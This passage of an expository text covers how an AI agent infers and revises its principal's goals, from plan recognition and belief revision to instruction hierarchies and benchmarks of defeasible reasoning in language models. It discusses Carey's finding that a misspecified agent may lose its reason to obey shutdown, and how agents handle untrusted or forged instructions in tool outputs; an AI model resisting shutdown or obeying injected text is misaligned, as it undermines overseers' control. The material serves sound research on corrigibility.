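The third action defeats the conclusion that she is clearing out the folder. The agent concludes that she is handing it over but still treats the other plan as possible. If it had tried to help by deleting the selected drafts after the second action, it would have destroyed what she was about to send to the lawyers.

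The assumption of fewest plans ranks possibilities by the number of plans, so it amounts to a ranked model and obeys rational monotony. After the second action the agent had implicitly concluded that there would be no inventory, so the inventory came as a surprise. Kautz proves that his completeness assumptions are a form of McCarthy's circumscription. The assumption of fewest plans isn't a form of circumscription, because circumscription compares sets by inclusion, not by size. The agents with the three reports differed in the same way.

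The library can mislead an agent that knows more than its principal. Suppose the agent knows from the start that a hold prevents deletion. It then concludes that she can't be clearing out the folder, and explains her first two actions as a handover plus a purchase of storage. But she may not have heard about the hold and may be trying to clear out the folder. Konolige and Pollack (1989), in *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, do not assume that a person's plan is correct from the observer's point of view. Their system weighs explicit arguments for and against each plan the observer might ascribe to the person. Here, one argument is that she can't be clearing out the folder because deletion is impossible, but that argument fails if she doesn't know deletion is impossible. The agent can then attribute to her a plan that will fail, and warn her.

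Waiting may be better than drawing either inference. Carberry's *Incorporating Default Inferences into Plan Recognition* describes a system that draws default conclusions about a user's plan but defers decisions that the evidence doesn't yet warrant. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an observer give weight to "clearing out or handing over" without dividing that weight between the two.

Plan recognition is harder to compute than the small example suggests. Kautz notes that checking whether a given number of plans is consistent with the observations is undecidable in general, so his programs use incomplete methods. Even these may have to consider about 2ⁿ ways of grouping n actions into plans, or about a million for 20 actions. Assuming that each new action continues the most recently active plan, where possible, reduces the number to roughly n, but that seems a poor assumption for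 someone who keeps switching between tasks.

### Probabilities over reward functions

Kautz's method treats common and rare plans alike. If the principal clears out folders every week and deals with lawyers once a year, selecting old drafts is probably the start of a clear-out, but the logic can't express this. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller) instead uses probabilities based on a model of how people carry out plans.

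The same idea works for goals in general. A *reward function* scores outcomes or courses of action, as the table did for the drafts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the *assistance game*, in which a person and an agent both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities from what the person does. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, so it never has to accept that she wants the drafts deleted.

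The principal may also have written a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat such a function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In their main example, a designer specifies rewards for crossing grass and dirt but doesn't think of lava. When the agent encounters lava, the stated rewards are little evidence of how she would value crossing it, so the agent plans cautiously and goes around. Similarly, if the principal scored tidiness by the number of old files removed while thinking of ordinary folders, that score is weak evidence of what she wants done with a folder under hold.

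This flexibility requires a lot of computation. To judge how well a candidate reward function explains what someone did, the agent usually has to work out what that person would have done if the function were correct, which means solving a planning problem for each candidate. It must then plan its own actions under the remaining uncertainty. This is manageable for a few interpretations of one request, but a realistic set of goals requires approximations.

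### Hypotheses with zero prior probability

The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. For a reward function R and evidence e,

P(R | e) = P(e | R) × P(R) / P(e).

If P(R) is zero, the right-hand side is zero however well R explains the evidence. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.7 to "she wants the drafts deleted", 0.3 to "she wants them archived" and 0 to "she wants them left in the folder". It archives one draft as a precaution, and she moves it back. The probability of this is 0.01 if she wants the drafts deleted, 0.05 if she wants them archived and 0.9 if she wants them left. The same thing happens with two more drafts, and the three corrections are independent given what she wants. The table compares this agent with one that gives "left" a prior probability of 0.001 and splits the rest between the other two in the same ratio.

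| Corrections seen | "Left" starts at 0: archived | "Left" starts at 0.001: archived | "Left" starts at 0.001: left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

After three corrections, the second agent is 95% sure that she wants the drafts left in the folder. The first is 98% sure that she wants them archived, even though she has reversed every attempt to archive them. Further corrections only make it more confident, because archiving explains them better than deletion does. (The corrections could also mean that she has changed her mind, which both agents ignore.)

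An agent with a plausibility ranking can recover even the reading it ranked last, as lexicographic revision did once the principal had ruled out the others. The probabilistic agent can't return to a reading that it gave zero probability at the start. In practice, designers usually exclude a reading by leaving it off the list, often because nobody thought of it, and rarely by writing down a zero.

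### When no hypothesis fits

Kautz assumes a complete library of plans, and he points out that a Bayesian who works with an exhaustive list of hypotheses makes the same kind of assumption. But the two kinds of agent react differently when the assumption is false. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990) observes that systems with a fixed plan library "simply fail" when they meet a novel plan, and it proposes supplying new planning information on demand. That failure is at least visible, whereas the Bayesian agent in the table keeps producing confident answers. Three such corrections have a probability of only 1 in 8,000 even if she wants the drafts archived, but dividing by P(e) removes this information from the posterior.

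An agent that represents goals as preference orderings detects some problems but misses others. In Boutilier's logic, it is a contradiction for the principal to prefer both B and not B in the same possible circumstances. If the planner finds that a goal is unachievable, the agent derives another. But if the principal fails to mention a preference, System Z treats her as indifferent, and the agent doesn't detect the omission.

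Kautz suggests letting any observed action be an error as one way to handle unexplained actions. In the folder example, after the inventory, "she is clearing out the folder and wrote the inventory by mistake" would then also require only two explanations, so the agent could no longer conclude that she is handing the drafts over. This approach also wrongly attributes a mistake to her if the real problem is a gap in the agent's library.

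Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied such gaps in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, with people who physically corrected a robot arm as it moved. When the robot had no hypothesis for what a person cared about, it still learned from the correction, often something the person hadn't intended. Keeping track of uncertainty didn't prevent this, because the robot assumed that one of its hypotheses was right. The researchers had the robot estimate how well a correction served any of its candidate objectives, and learn less from it if the fit was poor. In a user study, this reduced the unintended learning.

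With this method the tidying agent would learn little from the returned drafts, which is better than becoming 98% sure of the wrong answer. But it still wouldn't consider that the principal wants them left in the folder. It would need a new hypothesis for that, and she is the obvious person to supply one.

The agent could also reserve some probability for "none of the above". Suppose it gives this option 0.01, scales down the others, and assumes that under it each of ten possible responses from her is equally likely. The option then takes five corrections to become more probable than not, because such a vague hypothesis predicts each one only weakly. It doesn't specify what she wants either, but it gives the agent a reason to stop and ask. Five corrections may be acceptable when the drafts are only archived, but even one would be too many if the agent were deleting them.

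Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a missing hypothesis can affect whether an agent obeys an instruction to shut down. An agent that is uncertain about its principal's reward has a reason to obey, because the instruction is evidence that stopping is better. If its reward functions are misspecified, the instruction may not provide that evidence, and the agent then loses this reason to obey. Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on less than the whole set of hypotheses being right, such as one small, verified component. For the tidying agent, "stop" would then end the deletion immediately, whatever the agent believes about the drafts.

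## What should an agent conclude from an instruction?

An agent is preparing a sales report. It knows that its principal wants either a chart or a table in it, but not both, and it doesn't know which. She writes, "I want a chart." If she is clarifying what she wanted all along, the agent should conclude that she doesn't want a table. If this is a new wish, the agent can't conclude anything about the table, because she may have already wanted one and still want it alongside the chart.

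### Clarification or change of mind

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, who give an example of the same form about a book and a magazine, developed a theory to separate the two readings. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), they use *revision* for taking in new information about a static world and *update* for changing beliefs to match a world that has changed. One of their examples of an update is the database instruction "increase Joe's salary by 5%", which doesn't imply that the old salary was a mistake. According to Aravanis (2021), they argued that AGM revision was never meant for such cases.

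When the agent revises, it compares all the possibilities that fit the message and keeps the most plausible. When it updates, it takes each possibility it had left open, finds the closest ones in which the message is true, and pools the results. Suppose that "closest" means changing as few of her wishes as possible:

| Before the message | If she is clarifying | If she has a new wish |
|---|---|---|
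| chart only | chart only | chart only |
| table only | ruled out | chart and table |

Going from "table only" to "chart and table" changes one wish, while going to "chart only" changes two. So after updating, the agent believes that she wants a chart but has no view on whether she wants a table.

One of the postulates for update requires the agent to handle alternatives separately. If K₁ and K₂ are two descriptions of what she wants, and ⋄ stands for update, then

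(K₁ ∨ K₂) ⋄ A ≡ (K₁ ⋄ A) ∨ (K₂ ⋄ A).

AGM revision doesn't obey this rule. If an agent is sure of "table only" and revises with the same measure of closeness, it moves to "chart and table". But if it also considers "chart only" possible, it moves to "chart only" and rules out the table. Update violates Vacuity, because the agent gives up its belief that she doesn't want both even though the message contradicted nothing it believed. The basic postulates for update also allow possibilities that are not comparable in closeness, so someone who agrees with Stalnaker about the composers can still accept these postulates.

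The two readings have different consequences for earlier work. Suppose the agent put a table in last week's report based on the same vague request. If she is clarifying, that report was probably wrong too, and the agent should offer to fix it, but if she has a new wish, the report was right when she got it.

If "exactly one" described her wishes before the message, it may no longer hold. If the page has room for only one item, it still holds, and the agent should apply it to the new situation too. The closest possibility to "table only" is then "chart only", and both readings rule out the table.

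Update also has problems. An agent that only updates treats every surprise as a change in the world, so it never discovers that it had misread her. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) finds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi compared ten concrete update methods and found that most violate most of the postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable.

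They also argue that an update with "or" shouldn't turn into "one or the other but not both", as it does under minimal change. If she wanted neither item and now asks for "a chart or a table", the closest possibilities contain one item each, so the agent concludes that she would not want both. Under another postulate, updating by something the agent already believes changes nothing. So if it already believed that she wanted a table, her request for "a chart or a table" would leave its beliefs unchanged, which seems an odd response to a new request.

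Often the agent can't tell whether the user is clarifying an earlier request or has changed their mind. "I meant a chart" suggests clarification and "make it a chart after all" suggests a change of mind, but "I want a chart" fits both. Since the user wants a chart either way, the agent can start on it and keep any half-finished table until it finds out which reading is right.

### Which other beliefs have to go?

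Sometimes an agent has to give up a goal without replacing it. Suppose it has an email asking for a bar chart, and so believes that the principal wants a bar chart and therefore a chart. It then learns that a colleague wrote the email, about a different report. It should now stop believing that the principal wants a chart, without concluding that the principal doesn't want one.

In AGM theory this operation is *contraction*, written K ÷ A. *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1990) lists its postulates, including *Recovery*, K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A, which says that if the agent gives up A and then adds it back, it regains everything it believed before. Recovery gives the wrong result here, although it is meant to keep the loss of beliefs as small as possible. Suppose the principal now tells the agent that she would like a chart. By Recovery, the agent must again believe that she wants a *bar* chart.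 This requires it to have kept believing "if she wants a chart, she wants a bar chart" all along, although its only reason for that was the colleague's email. Sven Ove Hansson made examples of this form well known.

Doyle, borrowing terms from Gilbert Harman, distinguishes two views of belief. In a *coherence* theory such as AGM, the agent may change any belief directly as long as the resulting beliefs fit together. In a *foundations* theory, every belief must rest on another belief or on a starting point, and the agent can directly change only the starting points. Most AI programs followed the foundations view, including the truth maintenance systems that Doyle pioneered.

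In such a system, each belief carries one or more justifications. A justification lists beliefs that must be present and sometimes others that must be absent. The program removes a belief or plan only when none of its justifications still works. For the report, the records might look like this:

| Belief or plan | Recorded reasons | After c goes |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a licence for a plotting program | c, and no licence on file | goes |
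| Use the company colours in the chart | c, and the style guide | goes |
| Clean the sales figures | c; separately, the finance team needs them | stays |
| Send the report by Friday | her message about the deadline | stays |

The agent also keeps the general rule in the style guide. Korpusik, Łukaszewicz and Madalińska-Bugaj, in *Revising Structured Knowledge Bases*, criticise traditional accounts for giving every item in a knowledge base the same status. They separate what an agent observes or is told from its general, sometimes defeasible, knowledge. The colleague's email is something the agent was told, and discovering who wrote it gives the agent no reason to revise its beliefs about company colours.

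An agent's reasons for adopting a goal must ultimately rest on something other than its own conclusions. Suppose an email leads the agent to conclude that a user wants a chart, so it leaves an empty frame for one on page four. A later check of the page then treats the frame as evidence that the user wants a chart. If the agent counts both the belief as a reason for the frame and the frame as a reason for the belief, it keeps the goal even after losing the email. A program has to look for such circular support explicitly.

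If two messages from the principal disagree, records of reasons let the program find everything that rests on either message but give it no basis for choosing between them. AGM makes this choice using an ordering of all propositions by how reluctantly the agent would give them up. Doyle objects that most of the knowledge in AI systems is too incomplete and ambiguous to supply such an ordering. He proposes choosing with several partial preferences, such as "trust the newer message" and "trust the more detailed message", and accepting that there may be more than one best revision. But combining preferences resembles combining votes, and Doyle proves that no method of combining preferences meets all his conditions for rationality.

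If the agent has already bought a licence when the goal is withdrawn, relabelling a belief won't undo the purchase, so the agent should adopt a new goal, such as asking for a refund or telling the user about the cost.

### When should an agent drop an intention?

A plan is more than a conclusion from beliefs. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are commitments that save a limited agent from deliberating again at every step. They rule out conflicting options, and the agent shouldn't reconsider them without a reason. *GROVE*, Leask's thesis on how agents revise intentions, gives three such reasons: the intention has become impossible, it has already been fulfilled, or the agent has lost the desire behind it.

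Leask gives the example of a rover that collects rocks on Mars. One rock turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder, so the rover gives up on it. Another falls into the collection bin by accident, so the rover should stop trying to put it there, even though the rock didn't get there as planned. A third drops to the ground, and the rover should persist and pick it up again. Progress so far isn't a sufficient reason to continue with a plan, since an incompatible plan may still be preferable.

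For an agent with a principal, what matters is what the principal wants. If the agent is making a chart for her and learns that she never wanted one, it should stop, even if the chart is easy to make and nearly finished. If the plotting program crashes, that rules out only one way of making the chart, so the agent should look for another.

*Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, a 2024 conference paper by Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, extends this to actions with uncertain results. In its example, Theo has $5 and wants to attend a concert that costs $5. He thinks going to the ticket office gives him at least a 90% chance of getting in. Staying at home gives him at most a 1% chance, because the venue sometimes posts free tickets. He also considers buying a $5 drink. He could do both if he got a free ticket, but it would be foolish to plan on getting one.

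Beliefs and intentions are *θ-coherent*, for a chosen threshold θ, if some policy fulfils the intentions with probability greater than θ in at least one environment consistent with the beliefs. Theo may intend both the concert and the drink if θ = 0, but only one of them if θ = 0.05. If his friend Stan then rings to say that the band has become famous overnight, Theo's chance of getting a ticket falls to at most 1%, so even the concert alone is no longer 0.05-coherent. Theo first revises his beliefs without regard to his intentions, then revises his intentions to fit.

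Motamed and colleagues also separate *strong* beliefs, which concern the environment regardless of what the agent does, from *weak* beliefs, which assume that the agent carries out its intentions. While Theo intends to go to the concert, he weakly believes that he will have spent his $5. He can conclude this only because of the threshold. At θ = 0, staying at home and getting lucky would count as a way to attend, so he might still have the money.

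In the sales report example, "There will be a chart for Friday's meeting" is true only if the agent makes one. If the agent stored this as an ordinary fact, it might conclude that it needn't make the chart, since there will be one anyway. It might also still tell a colleague to expect a chart after dropping its intention to make one. If the agent stores the statement as a weak belief instead, it gives up the statement when it drops the intention.

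θ-coherence is too weak in one respect for an agent that acts for somebody else, because it requires only *some* environment compatible with the agent's beliefs. An agent that knows nothing about whether a design team delivers on time can therefore coherently rely on it at any threshold below 1, whereas an agent that has seen the team miss half its deadlines can't rely on it at 0.8. The uninformed agent needs a further rule, to find out about the team before relying on it.

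### Does the agent have to believe the message?

Motamed and colleagues keep the Success postulate, so Theo has to believe Stan, whatever other beliefs he gives up. That is reasonable if Stan is reliable, but Stan might be joking. An agent that reads email needs some way to disbelieve what it reads.

In *screened revision*, which David Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent keeps a core of protected beliefs. If a message is consistent with the core, the agent revises its other beliefs in the usual way. Otherwise it changes nothing. Hansson and colleagues later generalised this to *credibility-limited revision*, in which the agent accepts a message only if it belongs to a set of credible statements. This weakens the success postulate to the condition that the agent either believes the message or changes nothing.

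Suppose the agent's core includes the belief that its principal doesn't want client data made public, and a message from her account tells it to put the client list on the website. Under screened revision, the agent ignores the message. That protects the data but is too dismissive, because she may really have decided to publish the list. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision*, the 2019 paper that links belief revision to choice theory, allows a middle course in which the agent takes a message seriously without accepting it. The agent would stop believing that she wants the list kept private, without yet believing that she wants it public. It would then ask her which she wants, and publish nothing until she answered.

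The agent may also accept one part of a message without accepting the rest. If the same email asks for the chart in blue, the agent could follow that request because it is harmless. But if the agent suspects that someone has taken over the sender's account, that suspicion would apply to the whole email.

If A |~ B means that the agent would believe B after receiving A, then an agent that rejects A violates Reflexivity (A |~ A), the least controversial of the KLM postulates. A fixed set of credible statements is also the wrong test for what to reject, because what the agent should believe depends on who said it. For example, "delete the old drafts" may be credible from the principal and suspicious on a web page.

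### Ranking the sources

AI companies have written such rankings for their models. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels in the version of October 2025 are:

1. *Root*: fixed rules in the Model Spec.
2. *System*: further rules that only OpenAI can set.
3. *Developer*: instructions from whoever builds a product on the model.
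4. *User*: instructions from the person using it.
5. *Guideline*: defaults that context alone can override.
6. *No authority*: the model's own earlier messages, the output of tools, and quoted or untrusted text.

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level supersedes, or that look like mistakes. If it can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean towards assuming the earlier context is still relevant.

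Defaults are either guidelines, which users and developers can override implicitly, or user-level defaults, which they must override explicitly. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. In the terms of non-monotonic logic, a wider range of information can defeat a guideline than a user-level default. Requiring an explicit override protects against an agent abandoning a default through a series of plausible guesses about what somebody would want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) contrasts these defaults with a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override.

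This scheme resolves some of the earlier puzzles. If the principal writes "don't delete the drafts" and then "don't archive them", the two instructions don't contradict each other, so both apply and the agent leaves the drafts alone. Natural revision led the agent back to deleting them because it kept only a ranking, whereas this scheme keeps a list of instructions that still includes her first message. The scheme also blocks the circular reasoning about the empty frame on page four, since the model's own earlier output has no authority.

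OpenAI has since revised the text. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's announcements, reports that the version of 29 October 2026 organises its guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and revises the guidance on side effects and some defaults. The announcement mentions no change to the order of authority.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude trusts them in roughly that order, but the ranking isn't strict, because operators can't remove certain protections for users. Operators may adjust many of Claude's defaults, and users may adjust them further within the operators' limits. A short list of hard constraints stays fixed. Claude should look more closely at a request to loosen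 a default than at a request to be more careful.

That asymmetry makes sense for the folder under legal hold, because believing a forged notice of a hold would only leave some old drafts in place, while believing a forged notice that the hold has ended would lead the agent to destroy evidence.

The hold notice also shows why authority and reliability need separate rankings. The agent reads the notice through a tool, so under the Model Spec the notice has no authority by default. If the agent ignored it for that reason, it would delete the drafts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) explains that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Under Anthropic's constitution, instructions in documents and tool outputs count as information, not commands. The agent doesn't have to obey the notice,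 but should treat it as good evidence of a hold. Conversely, the principal has the final word on whether she wants a chart, but if she writes that the folder isn't under hold, the legal department's register is more likely to be right. An agent that used a single ranking for both would have to believe her over the register because it defers to her about the chart.

### Learning that she said it

An agent that treats a message as information needs to identify exactly what that information is. Let said(A) mean that the principal said A. The agent normally infers A from said(A), but this is a default, and a typing error, a joke or a stolen password can defeat it. Success then requires the agent to believe only that the message arrived, so it may still doubt the content. Reflexivity also holds, because said(A) |~ said(A) is true even when said(A) |~ A is not. So cases where the agent rejects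 a message don't refute either rule, although they seemed to refute both. Redescribing the evidence had the same effect on Rott's list of drafts and on the witnesses to the two coins.

Distinguishing s from said(s) also answers an everyday objection to Cautious Monotony. In the tidying example, the agent expects both deletion (d) and a summary (s) from the request (t). The principal then writes, "I'd like a summary." The agent may reasonably take this as the full list of what she wants and stop expecting d. Yet Cautious Monotony requires t ∧ s |~ d, since the agent already expected s. The two are consistent because the agent learned said(s) as well as s, and it had not concluded said(s) from t. If it had expected this exact message, it should already have accounted for what the message suggests about the drafts.

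Exact probabilities can show the difference. Suppose the principal wants one of three chart designs, each equally likely. The agent has prepared design 1 and asks her which of designs 2 and 3 it can throw away. She answers only that question, and picks at random if she wants neither. She says, "Throw away 3."

- If the agent conditions on "she doesn't want 3", designs 1 and 2 have probability 1/2 each.
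- If it conditions on her answer, it has to consider how likely she was to give it. That probability is 1/2 if she wants design 1, 1 if she wants design 2, and 0 if she wants design 3. Design 1 therefore has probability 1/3 and design 2 has probability 2/3.

The second calculation is correct, and the agent should switch to design 2. This is the Monty Hall puzzle with charts in place of doors. Her answer is true either way, but the agent's question determined which true answers she could give.

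The same approach helps when an instruction could be either a clarification or a change of mind. Suppose "chart only" and "table only" were equally likely at first. If she wanted a chart, she would write "I want a chart" with probability 0.8. If she wanted a table, she would write it only after changing her mind, with probability 0.1. In half of those cases, she would still want the table as well. The probability that she now wants both is then (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.06. These figures are invented, but they show how an agent can weigh revision against update instead of choosing one outright. It should plan for a chart alone, but the 6% chance that she also wants the table is a reason not to delete the one it has started.

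### When wording matters

Ordinary requests seem to break Left Logical Equivalence, under which logically equivalent premises have the same conclusions. Compare these two:

- "I want a chart."
- "I want a chart, or a chart and a table."

The two instructions have the contents c and c ∨ (c ∧ b), which are logically equivalent because both are true exactly when c is true. But the first suggests that the speaker doesn't want a table, because she would probably have mentioned it, while in the second she deliberately leaves open whether she wants one. An agent that drew the same conclusion from both would miss this difference.

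Word order can also matter. "Delete the duplicates and back up the folder" and "back up the folder and delete the duplicates" are equivalent if "and" is the ∧ of logic, but the backup will contain the duplicates only in the second case.

The two examples need different repairs. For the backup, the agent can include the times in the content. "Deletion, then backup" isn't equivalent to "backup, then deletion", so Left Logical Equivalence no longer applies. This doesn't help with the chart, because the two requests have the same content. The agent has to reason instead from the fact that she used those words. Her saying "a chart" doesn't logically imply her saying "a chart, or a chart and a table", or vice versa, so the rule doesn't require the agent to treat the two utterances alike.

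Under this defence, "I want a chart" and "a chart is what I want" are also different events, so the rule no longer guarantees that the agent treats them alike. The agent needs further defaults about which differences in wording mean something. Logic can't supply these defaults, because they depend on the language, the person and the conversation. They can also be wrong, so an agent should keep the principal's exact words alongside its interpretation. If its notes contain only "chart: yes, table: no", it can't later tell that the "no" was its own guess.

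## Do language models withdraw conclusions when they should?

Language models often don't withdraw conclusions when they should. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, many models kept a conclusion after learning a fact that defeated it. Most also did worse on a task when the user changed the request partway through than when the user stated it once. But models differ widely, and some of these drops in performance have little to do with withdrawing conclusions.

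### Tests on stated premises

Whether a model should have withdrawn a conclusion is easiest to judge when the model has been given all the relevant rules. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) wrote a program, described in *DERELAB*, that generates tests of this kind. Each test is a conversation that opens with some default rules and a hypothesis. A model might read that kitylus are normally atool and that Deraw is a kitylu, and be asked whether Deraw is atool. The invented words stop the model from answering from memory, as it could if the question were about penguins. Each later turn adds one fact, and the model again answers yes, no or unknown. The program works out the right answer at every turn from the rules and facts given so far.

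Nine models took part in 900 of these conversations. Qwen3-32B took part both with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. A third of the conversations used default rules like the one above. In the rest, subclasses inherited the properties of their parent classes unless something blocked the inheritance.

To see whether models resist unwelcome facts, Sadhu and colleagues compared two kinds of turn. In both, the model had just answered yes. In one kind the new fact supports the hypothesis, and in the other it defeats it. The *bias gap* is the difference in accuracy:

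bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts

A model that handles both equally well has a gap of 0.

| Model | Gap on default rules | Gap on inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
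| Gemma-4-12B | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −0.01 | 0.31 |

On default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating facts. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, after the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating facts doesn't establish this bias on its own. The right answer after a supporting fact is normally yes, so a model that simply repeated its last answer would also show a large gap, without weighing any evidence. With either habit, the tidying agent would read the hold notice and keep planning to delete the drafts.

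A model can also fail to withdraw a defeated conclusion at first and withdraw it later. When the right answer changed during a test on default rules, GPT-5.1 stuck to its first answer 43% of the time. GPT-5-mini did so only 2% of the time, despite its gap of 0.67. A late correction is fine in a quiz, but it doesn't help an agent that has already deleted the drafts.

The opposite mistake is to drop a conclusion because of an irrelevant fact. In the inheritance tests, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the facts about unrelated branches of the hierarchy, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. Rational monotony requires an agent to keep its conclusions when it learns an irrelevant fact, such as that today is Tuesday. Doing so is only useful if the model also changes its answer when it should, which GPT-5.1 did far more often on inheritance than on default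 rules.

Some models recognised a defeating fact but kept the conclusion. In the conversations about default rules, models also had to say whether each fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, but its answer about the hypothesis was right only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Answering yes to the hypothesis was wrong because a defeated default offers no support at all. In everyday English the two answers would be compatible, since evidence can weaken a case that is still good enough to accept, as often happens under an acceptance rule with a threshold.

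The models' labels depend heavily on the order of the questions. In the main experiment, the models always answered the question about the hypothesis first. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order, Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct labels for defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%, and the rate fell sharply for three of the four other models whose results they report. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had seemed free of bias on default rules, now had a gap of 0.26. The models may therefore lack a consistent judgment that the conclusion has fallen, rather than having one and failing to act on it.

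Thinking mode cut Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules from 0.67 to 0.01. However, reasoning before answering does not guarantee this improvement, since GPT-5-mini also does so and still has a gap.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on shorter inferences. The premises were *generics*, sentences such as "birds fly" that tolerate exceptions, and the models had to say whether a conclusion follows defeasibly. One of the 20 inference patterns is a simple case of the drowning problem. It asks whether Fido is hairy, given that dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. Logicians who want to avoid the drowning problem say yes. But in earlier experiments they cite, human subjects often resisted applying a default to an individual they knew to be an exception to another default. The study graded the models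 against experts, so a model could lose marks for reasoning as its users do.

Several leading models did well on the inference patterns that logicians agree on, but performance varied widely. Most models either failed to distinguish defeasible from deductive inference or read "birds fly" as "all birds fly". An agent that makes the second mistake treats its default about tidying as a strict rule, which still yields d after the agent finds the hold.

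Telling the models to reason step by step often made them worse. Among those that scored above 75% without this instruction, accuracy fell by about 11% on average. The result for Qwen3-32B came from a very different task, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. A long conversation contains many facts to keep track of, while a one-step inference about birds leaves little to work out. In the second case, extra reasoning may just lead a model to think of exceptions and reject a conclusion that was only meant to be defeasible.

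*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses harder problems, in which arguments attack one another. An attack can target a premise, a conclusion or the step between them, so the problems include both of Pollock's kinds of defeater. One of the twelve tasks resembles what an agent must do when it finds a hold notice. The model gets a set of arguments and an update, and must list every claim whose status changes and give its new status. A separate program computes the correct answers.

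Across all twelve tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0% of the 1,440 problems completely, Qwen3.5-27B solved 39.3% and GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.0%, each in its best setting. DeepSeek solved 57.5% on the first third of the levels and 35.0% on the last third, where the problems involve longer chains and more interacting arguments. The tasks test much more than withdrawal, and a model that finds all but one of the changed claims gets no credit. Models can improve with training, at least in this format. When Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with the program's verdicts as rewards, the share of new problems it solved rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The largest gains were on tasks that require constructing an argument, and the improvement carried over to only some other benchmarks.

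### When the user changes the request

Users rarely set out their rules in advance, and they may change a request several times before they are satisfied. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took problems with checkable answers from four existing benchmarks and built a conversation backwards from each. By the last turn, the simulated user's request matches the original problem, so the original answer key still applies. Before then, the user can reveal a detail she had left out, revise one she had given, or switch from a related task to the final one.

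In the main experiment she made two changes of each kind. All nine models did worse in mathematics, database queries and search, though DeepSeek V3.2 lost nothing in programming. GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics. Separate runs show which changes did the damage (accuracy in %):

| Changes made by the user | School mathematics | Database queries | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
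| None (single turn) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Of these changes, a revision most clearly requires the model to withdraw something, and revisions lowered GPT-5.5's scores very little. The 2-point drop in mathematics amounts to four problems out of 200. Databases and search had only 100 problems each, and programming had 50, so chance could account for many of the smaller differences. Switching tasks lowered scores more than revisions did in mathematics and database queries, so the fall from 99.0% to 80.5% is weak evidence that models keep relying on what a user has taken back.

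A further test on mathematics gave a similar result. After each turn, Tack and colleagues had GPT-5.1 state what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% of the time after two switches. Models apparently cope with revisions such as "Brooklyn, not New York" but have more trouble working out which details of the old task carry over to a new one. The tidying agent would face that problem if its principal wrote "never mind the tidying, just close the project". She would have dropped the request to tidy, but she might still want the summary.

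Some of the worst results have other causes. In programming, GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% because it kept using up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by looking through the code. Failing to act is a serious fault, but a better theory of belief revision would not fix it.

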